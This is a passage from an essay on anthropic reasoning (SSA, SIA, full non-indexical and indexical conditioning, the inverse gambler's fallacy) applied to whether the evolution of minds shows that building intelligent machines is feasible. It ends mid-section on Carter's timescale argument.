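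The Sleeping Beauty problem is a more difficult case for defenders of SSA. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. David Lewis argued that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Others, including Neal, answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. This reasoning resembles SIA, and Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

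### Ten to the power of a thousand

We can apply the same two rules to Hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level minds, and Non-hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that most do. Someone who accepts SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, learns nothing from their own existence about which hypothesis is true. Under either hypothesis, all members of that class come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This assumes that the universe is large enough to contain at least one civilisation even if Hard Intelligence is true.

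SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a ratio of about 10^1000, because there would be that many times more observers like us if it were true. Hardly any other evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that everything else we know made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable. The odds against it would still be 10^976 to 1, and someone who accepts SIA should be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

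The choice between SSA and SIA matters for feasibility, though less than these numbers suggest. In the earlier example, a person gives engineers a 90% chance of building minds if minds are not hard to evolve and a 30% chance if they are. If that person starts out undecided about evolution, their overall estimate is 60%. It stays at 60% under SSA and rises to 90% under SIA. It can't rise further, because the remaining doubt is about whether engineers could build minds even if minds are not hard to evolve.

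Someone who can't decide between the rules can still favor Non-hard Intelligence. If they gave each rule a 50% chance of being right and averaged the results, the probability of Non-hard Intelligence and the engineers' chance of success would both be 75%. Dorst and Dorst reach a similar conclusion about fine-tuning. They think we should be uncertain whether an ideal reasoner would count it as evidence for design, and that this uncertainty is a reason to become somewhat more confident in design.

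### The price of the Self-Sampling Assumption

SSA gives no answer until you choose a reference class, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose your reference class in God's Coin Toss contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms. Everyone in it has the same evidence as you, so learning your room number leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

The result about evolution is just as sensitive to the choice of reference class. Suppose the class includes every animal with experiences, such as crows and octopuses on planets that never produce anything cleverer. If Hard Intelligence is true, the share of that class with human-level minds is roughly 10^1000 times smaller than if Non-hard Intelligence is true. Finding yourself to be a person would then favour Non-hard Intelligence by about as much as it does under SIA. The usual conclusion, that our existence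 is no evidence about q, requires leaving these animals out. One can defend leaving them out on the grounds that crows don't ask how hard it is for minds to evolve, but that criterion would also exclude the many people who never ask.

Neal thinks this arbitrariness is fatal. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, on which reasonable people may also differ. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should have no influence on factual questions. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom proposes living with the problem by treating an application as more rigorous the less it requires of the reference class. Physicists face a related difficulty. Azhar and Linnemann argue in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle* that even the phrase "our presence as observers",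 from the physicist Brandon Carter's original statement of the principle behind selection effects, has no unique interpretation in the theories where people apply it.

SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument. Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far. If you are a random sample from all humans who will ever live, being born this early is more probable if there will be a few hundred billion people than if there will be hundreds of trillions, so you should expect humanity to end sooner than you otherwise would. Neal considers this absurd and offers a parallel case. Suppose you live in a Himalayan village of 100 people that you know is the highest in the world, but you have no idea whether the world population is a few million or a few billion. The same reasoning would make the smaller figure a thousand times more likely, merely because you live so high up.

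Combining SSA with SIA removes both problems. Suppose that on some hypothesis the reference class contains C observers, D of whom have exactly your evidence. The probability of your evidence is D/C under SSA, and SIA multiplies the prior probability of the hypothesis by C. Multiplying D/C by C gives D, so the size of the class cancels out, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence.

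### The price of the Self-Indication Assumption

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. In it, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that there are ten trillion intelligent species and the other that there are ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If physicists then ran an experiment that favoured the second theory, the philosopher would dismiss it, because the chance of fraud or error in any experiment is much greater than one in a trillion. It seems unreasonable to be so sure of a cosmological theory when no experiment favours it.

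Neal answers that the objection mixes cases where theories differ on how large the universe is with cases where they differ on how densely observers occupy a universe of a given size. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ on density, which is the case where he thinks SIA gives the right answer.

He imagines that a dozen beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun, and would do so whether or not planets produce minds. The ones in the Sun notice that people have evolved on Earth. For them, Earth is just the planet that happens to be nearby, so the evolution of minds there is ordinary evidence. If minds evolve on most planets, this was to be expected, but if they evolve on 1 in 10^1000, the chance of it happening on Earth was only 1 in 10^1000. The beings should therefore favour Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000 to 1. Once we have talked to them, they know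 everything we know about this question, so it would be odd for us to disagree with them.

A defender of SSA can restore agreement by putting people and star-beings in the same reference class. Before noticing us, the star-beings would have to favour the hypothesis that minds on planets are rare, because a randomly chosen observer is more likely to be a star-being if there are few people. Noticing us would return them to their original probabilities. Neal regards this as another form of the Doomsday Argument. Sharing a reference class also makes the answer depend on how many star-beings there are. If each star had trillions of them, people using SSA would agree that minds are common, though it is hard to see why the population of the Sun's atmosphere should affect our view of how easily minds evolve on planets.

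Neal's argument is persuasive if one thinks our evidence is that this planet succeeded. The star-beings illustrate this evidence well because they are neighbours of the planet who would have existed whether or not it succeeded. Our planet has no such neighbours, and someone who thinks we know only that some planet succeeded can say that the star-beings would have had better evidence than we do.

Even Neal is uncomfortable with some of the consequences. In one of his examples, a calculation using Newton's theory of gravity gives a thousand Earth-like planets in the galaxy, and a second using Einstein's gives a billion. On ordinary grounds, including the chance of a mistake in the second calculation, the two answers are equally likely. SIA makes a billion a million times more likely than a thousand, even if nobody has checked the arithmetic. For theories that differ in the size of the universe,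 he offers no companions who would support SIA, and only doubts that anyone has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to them.

SIA is even harder to accept if the universe might be infinite. Shulman and Bostrom note that under SIA, anyone who gives any positive probability, however small, to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Some defenders of SIA accept this. Others may think the rule works only for finite worlds, but then they need to explain what to do if cosmologists conclude that the universe is infinite, as many theories of its early expansion imply.

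### The empty sky and simulated people

SIA does not favour a value of q as high as possible, because we also know that we see no aliens. If minds evolved easily on every suitable planet, some civilisation would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. Neal shows the trade-off with a simple model. Let p be the chance that someone with your exact memories evolves on Earth if nobody interferes. The same causes that raise p also make other species more common, so the expected number of species that would have interfered by now is kp, where k depends on how readily species travel or signal. The chance that none did is about e^(−kp), so the chance that you exist is

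p × e^(−kp).

This is greatest when kp = 1, meaning that we should expect about one other species to have interfered. As minds become more common beyond that point, fewer observers see the empty sky that we see.

The limit also reduces how much SIA changes estimates for particular causes. Neal considers one factor that affects p, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, and gives it an average prior estimate of 0.111. SIA raises the estimate to 0.137 if species never interfere with one another, but leaves it at 0.111 in a version of the model with plenty of potential interference. The overall chance of minds can still shift a lot without any single cause accounting for the shift.

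The Great Filter is whatever explains why we see no other civilisations in space. Under SIA, it is more likely to come after the evolution of intelligence than before, since that allows more observers like us. For example, interstellar travel may be impossible, or civilisations may nearly always destroy themselves first. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even someone who initially gave such explanations only 0.1% credence would end up favouring them over the explanation that intelligence is rare. This supports the premise that minds are easy to evolve, but worsens the outlook for civilisations. Katja Grace argues that it also counts against very capable machines. Advanced AI should be better than people at crossing interstellar space, so if something stops every civilisation from doing so, that is some evidence against AI powerful enough to manage it.

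Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument may make Grace's point irrelevant. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could create vastly more people with our experiences than ever evolved. Under SIA, even a small probability that this happens makes it nearly certain that we are simulated, in which case what we see in the sky may not really be there. SIA then favours minds evolving often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, but it barely favours higher rates, which would add few observers. So SIA still gives Hard Intelligence negligible probability, while allowing minds to be some orders of magnitude rarer than one civilisation per solar system. It also supports the feasibility of AI directly, since advanced AI would make huge simulated populations easier to create. People who find these conclusions too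 implausible to accept have a reason to doubt SIA.

### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal rejects both SSA and SIA as ad hoc. He thinks we need only the ordinary principle of taking all the available evidence into account. In his method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), you condition on the fact that someone exists with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the further "indexical" fact that this person is you.

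Suppose there are N habitable planets, each of which produces observers with probability q, and let ε be the tiny chance that a planet with observers produces someone with exactly your memories. The chance that such a person exists somewhere is then about Nqε, provided this is much less than 1. This chance is proportional to q, so FNC favours common minds just as strongly as SIA does. Unlike SIA, FNC needs no reference class. Neal illustrates this advantage with the theory that bacteria are intelligent. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, so SIA initially makes the theory 10^21 times more probable, and a second step using SSA is needed to cancel the increase. Under FNC the theory does not become more probable at all, because intelligent bacteria would not make it any more likely that you exist.

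FNC stops working if the universe is so large that your exact memories are bound to occur somewhere, because conditioning on them would then tell you nothing. Neal estimates that the universe would have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe for this to happen, but an infinite universe would be large enough. He recommends ignoring the problem for now, which he says everyone does in everyday life.

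Brewer and colleagues, writing about twenty years after Neal, agree with him that one should condition on everything one knows, but find his conclusions too strong. They imagine a woman named Alice who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. Suppose she starts out giving equal weight to every order of magnitude for the chance that life arises on a planet. Under FNC, she should conclude from her existence alone, with 99.9% probability, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

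Their alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), adds one more step. The evidence is that Alice exists and also that Alice is the observer whose memories we are analysing, as if someone had selected her at random from all the observers there are. Let M be the total number of observers in the universe, and now let ε be the chance that any one of them is Alice in every detail. The calculation then goes as follows:

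1. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is about εM.
2. If she exists, the chance of selecting her is 1/M.
3. The chance of both is εM × 1/M = ε, whatever M is, as long as there is at least one observer. If there are none, it is 0.
4. Averaging over the possible values of M gives ε times the probability that at least one observer exists.

Since ε is the same whatever q is, the likelihood of q is proportional to the chance of at least one success in N attempts, which is

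1 − (1 − q)^N.

Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with N = 10^6, although they note that the real number of habitable planets may be much larger. If q is 10^-9, the likelihood is about 0.001. If q is 10^-6, we would expect one planet with observers, and the likelihood is about 0.63. If q is 0.1, the likelihood is less than 1 by under 10^-45,000.

Our existence is therefore strong evidence against values of q far below 1/N, but almost no evidence about which larger value is right. The next table shows how strongly our existence favours q = 0.1 over smaller values under each method when N is 10^6. The SSA column takes evolved observers as the reference class and assumes that some exist. The last column ignores the fact that we see no signs of intelligent life elsewhere.

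| Value of q compared with 0.1 | SSA | FIC | SIA or FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10^-6 | 1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 10^-9 | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 million to 1 |

FIC formalises the point about the lottery programme, which was sure to find a guest only if enough people had bought tickets. It gives little help to someone arguing from evolution to engineering, because with 10^22 habitable planets, a q of 10^-20 has a likelihood of almost exactly 1 even though it makes minds extremely rare. How strongly our existence counts against Hard Intelligence depends on the size of the universe. If there are only 10^24 living planets, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^976 to 1, but if there are many more than 10^1000, it favours neither.

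Neal had considered and rejected this alternative in 2006. He thought that counting the fact that you are Alice as extra evidence would require each person to have, and know, a unique "essence" beyond their memories. Brewer and colleagues reply that the random selection is only a way of describing uniform probabilities. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant can give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone chose the winning door at random. This explains what the selection step means, but doesn't show that it is correct. The star-beings' testimony would still support FNC, and FIC also reproduces the Doomsday Argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept in a mild form.

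### Does the reference class disappear?

Selecting Alice from all observers requires deciding who counts as an observer, so FIC seems to share SSA's worst problem. Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem is an illusion that comes from thinking about population sizes instead of proportions.

They conclude that the choice of reference class doesn't matter if the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to know how the populations of various countries compare. The likelihood of her being born there is proportional to the share of the reference class who are Welsh, which is smaller if the class is the United Kingdom and North America than if it is Wales and the United States. That smaller share equals the share of the class who are British multiplied by the share of Britons who are Welsh, and Alice's birth is evidence about both factors.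 If her prior beliefs about them are independent, she should reach the same conclusion about the Welsh share of Britain whichever class she uses, so long as it includes all of Britain.

This works well for countries. For the abundance of minds, Brewer and colleagues take conscious observers as the class, deliberately leave the definition vague, and expect other choices to make little difference. But a simple calculation suggests that the choice can matter a lot. Suppose all N planets have animals, people evolve on each planet with probability q, and animals always far outnumber people. If the class includes only people, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − q)^N, as before. If it also includes animals, the chance that Alice exists is still proportional to Nq, but the chance of selecting her is now one divided by the number of animals. That number is proportional to N and hardly depends on q, so the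 likelihood, which is the product of the two chances, is proportional to q. With a million planets, our existence now favours q = 0.1 over q = 10^-6 by 100,000 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 before.

Brewer and colleagues could say that the larger class adds evidence, namely that Alice is a person and not a mouse. They do hold that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large share of conscious beings. But if one piece of evidence can move the odds this far, we need to know whether to include it, and requiring a class "large enough for the question" doesn't settle that. The question is how often living planets fail to produce people, which seems like a reason to include the creatures on planets without people. So their result shows that the choice of reference class is harmless for many questions about proportions, but it apparently matters for this one. They support the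 general claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

### Deciding without a probability

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests asking which decisions are best without first settling which probabilities are right. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $4 in total after tails, because she wakes twice, and loses $3 after heads. If she cares about her total winnings, she should accept, as if the probability of heads were 1/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should decline, as if the probability of heads were 1/2, because she is equally likely to average a $2 gain or a $3 loss.

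The same approach applies to a civilisation deciding whether to fund a project that will succeed only if minds are easy to evolve and to build. If it cares about the total net benefit to all civilisations in its position, it should choose as a believer in SIA would, because there are far more such civilisations if minds evolve easily. If it cares about the average net benefit, it should choose as a believer in SSA would.

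## Does an improbable success show that there were many attempts?

Some people start from an enormous number of attempts, N, and conclude that very capable minds must exist somewhere, however small the chance of success per attempt, q. Others argue in the opposite direction, concluding that N must be enormous because minds exist despite being improbable.

### Enough attempts make almost anything happen

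The large-universe argument relies on the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is above zero, a big enough universe brings this chance close to 1 without changing q, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Reaching 99% takes about 4.6/q attempts.

The table shows how many attempts a universe needs for a 99% chance of success, and a builder's chance of success in only 1,000 attempts with the same chance per attempt.

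| Chance per attempt (q) | Attempts needed for a 99% chance | Builder's chance with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1 in 10^17 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 4.6 × 10^1000 | 1 in 10^997 |

Given enough attempts, the mind almost certainly exists in every row, but the builder has a reasonable chance only in the top row. The same is true of guessing passwords. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters. If 10^30 people scattered across a vast universe each made one guess at a randomly chosen password, about 50 of them would guess correctly, yet guessing such passwords is not feasible for anyone.

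The argument also assumes that q is above zero. This is safe for minds like ours, since one planet has produced them. Whether it is true for minds far beyond ours is part of what people disagree about, and if q is zero for such minds, a larger universe would still not produce them.

### Brains assembled by accident

In the most extreme version of the argument, minds appear by chance, without evolution or engineering. Atoms in random motion occasionally bunch together. Given unlimited time in the right conditions, they would eventually form a working human brain with apparent memories of a life it never had. Physicists call such a brain a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the order around us might be a chance fluctuation in a mostly disordered universe.

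A crude calculation shows roughly how small q is. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms. Suppose, far too generously, that each atom has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the right place. The chance that they all are is then 1 in 10^(10^26), or 1 in a number written as a 1 followed by a hundred trillion trillion zeros. If the right conditions last for ever, N is infinite and such brains are certain to appear. But an engineer who kept a box of suitable atoms and checked it a trillion times a second for 14 billion years would make only about 4 × 10^29 attempts, which would remove about 30 of those zeros from the odds.

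A kind of mind can be certain to exist without being any easier to make on purpose. The odds against a brain assembling at random are also no evidence that other methods are hard, since reproduction routinely produces brains.

Cosmologists have not settled what will happen in the far future of our universe, which determines whether it will produce Boltzmann brains. Many of them distrust any theory that predicts such brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Anyone who believed such a theory would have to conclude that they were probably a Boltzmann brain, and so had no reason to trust their memories of the evidence for it.

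### The gambler and the double six

The inference from an improbable success to many attempts often comes up in debates about design. *Is our universe a mere fluke?* sets out a popular version, which holds that although an ordered universe like ours is extremely improbable, one would arise somewhere given indefinitely many chance events, so chance is enough to explain the order we see.

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking compared this reasoning to a gambler's mistake. An onlooker asks a gambler to bet on whether the next roll of the dice is the first of the evening or one of many. The gambler pays a small fee to see the roll before betting. It comes up double six, and he decides that there have probably been quite a few rolls. He has wasted the fee, because fair dice come up double six one time in 36 whether the roll is the first or the hundredth, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Hacking called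 this the inverse gambler's fallacy, after the gambler's fallacy, which is to think that a double six is due because none has come up for a while.

Hacking was criticising the idea that our universe is one of a long sequence. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, extended the charge to every kind of multiverse, meaning a collection of many universes whose physical constants may differ. Many physicists and philosophers infer a multiverse from the apparent fine-tuning of our own constants for life. Suppose each universe permits life with probability q, and call ours α. There are two ways to state the evidence:

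- Some universe permits life. This has probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which rises with N.
- α permits life. According to White, this has probability q, whatever N is.

White argued that we have to use the more specific statement, because the requirement of total evidence forbids replacing a piece of evidence with a weaker one that follows from it. Suppose White feels sick and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick. But White knows that he himself feels sick, and Adam's drinking doesn't make that any more likely.

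Critics replied that Hacking had ignored a selection effect, since nobody could have observed a universe without life. In an example from P. J. McGrath, Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and someone wakes her only if at least one of them rolls a double six. Her chance of waking is 2.8% with one player and 94% with a hundred, so waking favours a hundred players over one by about 34 to 1. White answered with a case in which each player is paired with a different sleeper, and Jane wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Her chance of waking is then 1 in 36 however many players there are. White thinks this is our situation, because if a different universe had been the one to support life, other beings would have lived in it. McGrath's example would fit only if we had been something like disembodied spirits, waiting for any universe that could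 house us.

One objection to both cases is that Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe. *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (Goff 2024) offers a case without this feature. Jane discovers that she was an IVF baby, and that her mother's doctor had decided to fertilise the egg only if a roll of the dice came up double six. She would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had done the same with other eggs. She could reasonably infer many rolls if the doctor might have kept rolling for her egg, but this would correspond to our own universe having many tries at its constants, which is not what multiverse theorists propose.

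The egg in Goff's case, like the sleeper in the earlier one, is a particular thing that existed whether or not the dice came up double six. It is less clear that our universe would have existed whatever its constants were. Some philosophers suggest that a universe has its constants essentially, so that one with different constants would not have been ours. Goff replies that our universe could have had other constants in the multiverse physicists mostly discuss, which combines string theory with eternal inflation. Boyce, in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, thinks White's objection holds whether or not our universe could have had other constants. If it could not, then given that our universe exists, it permits life with probability 1, however many other universes there are.

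### When the evidence is about yourself

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, agree with White that we must use our specific evidence, but deny that he has shown how probable that evidence is. White infers that "α permits life" has probability q because every universe has a chance q of permitting life. This inference can fail if the way the name "α" was assigned depends on which universes permit life.

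Isaacs and colleagues give an example with two universes labeled "Universe One" and "Universe Two" on the outside, where nobody inside can see the labels. Let β name Universe One if Universe One contains life, and Universe Two otherwise. Whichever universe β turns out to be, its physical chance of containing life was q. Yet the probability that β contains life is 1 − (1 − q)^2, because β is lifeless only if both universes are. Living beings also gave the name "α" to the place where they found themselves. Isaacs and colleagues think it is unclear what probability "α permits life" should have, and so whether it is independent of N, though they do not claim that α works just like β. White later regretted using the name "α" and restated his argument in terms of what "I" observe.

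Philosophers have no agreed method for handling self-locating evidence, which is evidence about one's own place in the world. Isaacs and colleagues compare three leading rules. Two are versions of SSA and SIA. The third, Compartmentalized Conditionalization, treats "I am in a black room" as equivalent to "someone is in a black room".

A small example shows how the rules differ. There are three equally likely worlds. World 1 has one person, in a black room. World 2 has one person, in a white room. World 3 has two people in a black room and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out World 2.

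| Rule | What raises a world's probability | World 1 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | Someone has your evidence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | The number of people with your evidence | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| SSA | The share of people with your evidence | 3/5 | 2/5 |

Isaacs and colleagues apply the rules to the multiverse by treating each universe as a room with at most one person in it. There are either one or four rooms, and each is equally likely to be any of four colours. The colour stands for everyday details of your experience, and you again find yourself in a black room. The next table shows the factor by which seeing black multiplies the odds of four universes rather than one, first if every universe is sure to contain someone and then if each has only a one in ten chance of containing someone. In the formulas, r is the probability that a given observer has your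 everyday evidence, which here is 1/4.

| Rule | q = 1 | q = 1/10 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 2.73 | 3.85 | (1 − (1 − qr)^N) / qr |
| SIA | 4 | 4 | N |
| SSA | 1 | 3.44 | (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q |

When life is improbable, all three factors are well above 1, so under every rule our being alive is evidence for many universes. The rules differ on whether the improbability of life makes this evidence stronger. Under SIA it doesn't, because the expected number of observers is q in one universe and Nq in N universes, so the ratio is N whatever q is. White had argued that under SIA, fine-tuning would weaken the case for a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues point out that q cancels, but they agree with him that an argument based on SIA is not really about fine-tuning. Under SSA, by contrast, our being alive is evidence for many universes only because life is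 improbable.

Under SSA, our existence is evidence against a single universe in this example, because a single universe would probably be empty. This is consistent with the earlier result that our existence is no evidence about q under SSA, since that result assumed a universe large enough to contain someone under either hypothesis about q.

Compartmentalized Conditionalization has few defenders. In a case adapted from Ruth Weintraub, a fair coin determines which lights three people see. After heads, one person sees a red light and two see green, and after tails, two see red and one sees green. If you are one of the three and see red, tails should be twice as likely as heads. But this rule leaves the odds even, because it uses only the fact that someone sees red, which is true either way.

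### The library

The rule also leads to strange conclusions about ordinary life. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that there is either one universe or 10^100 of them, with initial odds of about a million to one against the multiverse. They then use the library from a Jorge Luis Borges story, which contains every possible 410-page book in a certain format. There are well over 10^4000 such books, and fewer than 10^150 would fit in one universe of the size they consider.

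Suppose you read one of these books of random letters. It is extremely unlikely that anyone would ever read exactly this text, but it is nearly 10^100 times more likely with 10^100 universes than with one. If your evidence is only that someone reads it, the odds become about 10^94 to 1 in favour of the multiverse. Reading a history of the Napoleonic Wars would have much the same effect, and even eating a sandwich is likely to provide enough detail. Evidence like this can hardly ever count against a multiverse, because you can see that brown horses exist but can't check every universe to rule out blue ones.

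The details of the book don't matter under SIA or SSA, so r doesn't appear in their formulas. SIA still favours the multiverse by 10^100 to 1, just because you exist. Only SSA avoids drawing extravagant conclusions from mundane evidence. The example shows the problem with treating the human mind as special evidence of many attempts because it is an especially remarkable outcome. If all that counts is that something so improbable happened somewhere, a page of gibberish is equally good evidence.

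### What the theorems assume

Since all three rules have serious problems, Isaacs and colleagues ask whether some better rule could avoid the conclusion that our existence supports a multiverse. They prove that our evidence favours N universes over one whenever N is more than 1 and less than 1/q, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Universes are independent of one another, and each has the same chance of turning out in any given way however many there are.
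- Exact duplicates of a universe provide their inhabitants with the same evidence.
- If two possible worlds contain matching inhabited universes, our evidence favours neither over the other, even if one of them also contains more empty universes.
- We are certain that someone exists.

They regard the first two as idealisations. Independence fails, for instance, if there is a God who wants life in at least one universe but doesn't care how many universes there are. Another theorem removes the upper limit on N but adds the assumption that if every universe contained life, our evidence would not favour a single universe. They are less confident of this assumption, because under SSA it fails if our universe has fewer inhabitants than one would expect.

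The proof for two universes shows where a defender of White has to disagree. The chance that exactly one universe is inhabited is q if there is one universe and 2q(1 − q) if there are two, which is nearly twice as high when q is small. By the third assumption, we can't tell from our evidence whether there is an empty universe next to the inhabited one, so the evidence favours two universes. White can reply that if only one of two universes is inhabited, there was a 50% chance that it would be this one. Halving 2q(1 − q) gives q(1 − q), and adding q^2 for the case where both are inhabited gives q, the same as for one universe.

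The halving makes sense if there was already a fact about which universe was "this one" before either had life in it. There was such a fact about White's sleeper and Goff's egg. If "this one" only means "the one where observers appeared", the halving has no basis.

### Later replies

Boyce (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Indexical Evidence*, defends White by separating two facts that Isaacs and colleagues treat as one: that our universe exists and that it is fine-tuned. In Boyce's example, two coin tosses decide whether each of two rooms exists. Each room that exists contains a sleeper, who wakes only if a roll of the dice comes up double six. The probability that both rooms exist is 1/4 at first. Jane wakes up in one of the rooms. The fact that her room exists raises the probability of two rooms to 1/2, because the other room still has an even chance of existing. The unlikely roll that woke her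 does not raise it further on any of the three rules. The probability stays at 1/2 on a rule that generalises SIA, and falls very slightly, to 71/143, on Boyce's versions of the other two rules.

In *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, presented at a physics conference, Boyce (2025) restated this position, arguing that the mere existence of our universe may be evidence for others but its fine-tuning is not.

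This defence requires treating the existence of our universe as background knowledge when we assess its fine-tuning. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, objects that leaving our universe's existence out of the evidence introduces a bias if the rival theories give it different probabilities. Ruyant compares universes to lottery tickets. Printing more tickets raises the chance that someone wins only by bringing more tickets into existence, yet the low chance of each ticket still matters to the inference.

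Ruyant nevertheless doubts the argument for a multiverse, because it compares a theory that explains the constants with one that takes them as given. There may be single-universe explanations that nobody has thought of.

In *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*, Saad considers what to believe while the dispute is unresolved. In Saad's example, one coin toss decides whether one or two people will roll dice. Another decides whether you wake only if a particular roller gets a double six, as in White's case, or if any roller does, as in McGrath's. If you don't know how either coin landed, waking up raises the probability of two rollers from 50% to about 60%. Saad concludes that unless we are certain White is right, fine-tuning should make us somewhat more confident of a multiverse.

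In this model, the evidence is neutral if White is right. Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if his objection succeeds, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe. If they are correct, the evidence tends to count against many universes if White is right and for them if he is wrong, so uncertainty about his objection no longer guarantees an increase in the probability of many universes.

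### Planets and ancestors

Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, looks for cases closer to our own than dice and sleepers. One is Earth, which is also fine-tuned for life in its size, chemistry and distance from the Sun. Few people find this deeply puzzling, because there are a huge number of planets and we could only have evolved on a suitable one.

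Friederich's other case is our ancestors. Over the past 500 million years every one of them survived to adulthood and reproduced, although animals in the wild often die young. Natural selection explains why they were well adapted, but not why none of them failed. Many of their siblings and cousins did fail, and we picked out this line of animals because it led to us.

Friederich argues that these cases only seem to vindicate the inference to many attempts, because we already have independent evidence of the other planets and the unlucky siblings. Without that evidence, a sceptic could coherently call Earth's suitability a lucky coincidence and accuse anyone who inferred other planets of the inverse gambler's fallacy. The accusation makes no practical difference once we have the evidence. He suggests that our standards of rationality may not determine whether inferring a multiverse is a fallacy,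 and that independent evidence of other universes would make the question moot. A collision between another universe and ours could have left such evidence, but Friederich expects it to be very hard to obtain.

Astronomers have supplied this kind of evidence for planets, so we know that N is large, and the argument about evolved minds does not need the disputed inference. The remaining question is how a large N should affect our estimate of q. The example of the ancestors suggests an answer. All of them left descendants, but nobody concludes from this that any given fish was likely to do so.

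### Many attempts or better odds

Hacking's gambler knows that the dice are fair. If he had thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that someone had loaded them to land on double six every time, he could have raised that to about 27% after seeing a double six, without committing a fallacy. Nobody knows the odds for evolution, so a success that looks improbable may mean that there were many attempts or that q is higher than we thought. Only a higher q would be encouraging for builders.

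Suppose q is either 1/2 or 1 in 10 billion, N is either 1 or a trillion, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. When we then take into account that minds exist, the results depend on how we describe that evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood | Probability that N is a trillion | Probability that q is 1/2 | Probability that q is 1/2 once we know N is a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some planet produced minds | 1 − (1 − q)^N | 80% | 60% | 50% |
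| This planet produced minds | q | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| We exist, using SIA | Nq | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the top row, a large N and a high q are competing explanations for the existence of minds, which makes both more likely. Once we learn from telescopes that N is large, a high q is no longer needed as an explanation, and its probability falls back to 50%. In general, if many attempts explain the success, q need not be much higher than 1/N. Explaining our existence by many attempts therefore weakens the inference to feasibility, but it is not evidence that minds are hard to build.

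The middle row applies White's description of the evidence to planets. On this description, our success is strong evidence that q is high, but it isn't evidence of many attempts. So someone who wants to argue from evolution to engineering has a reason to side with White. Anyone who takes our existence as a sign of many attempts usually can't also take it as a sign of good odds. The exception is SIA, which lets one success support both conclusions but has the drawbacks we saw earlier, including near-certainty about the size of the universe.

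A builder's chance of success rises with the number of attempts the builder can make, regardless of how many were made on other planets. If one trial in a million works, a laboratory that can run a million independent trials has a 63% chance of at least one success. With the same odds per trial, a builder would have practically no chance if each trial took a planet and a billion years.

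## What does the timing of evolution tell us about how hard intelligence is?

Everyone who asks how hard it is for minds to evolve lives on a planet where they did, but minds could appear early or late in a planet's habitable period. We appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably end life here in about another billion. Because the date could have been different, it can be evidence about q, the chance that a given planet produces minds. This is true even under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which implies that the mere fact that minds evolved here is not evidence about q.

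### Carter's three timescales

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the date of our arrival that intelligent life is rare. He compared three lengths of time:

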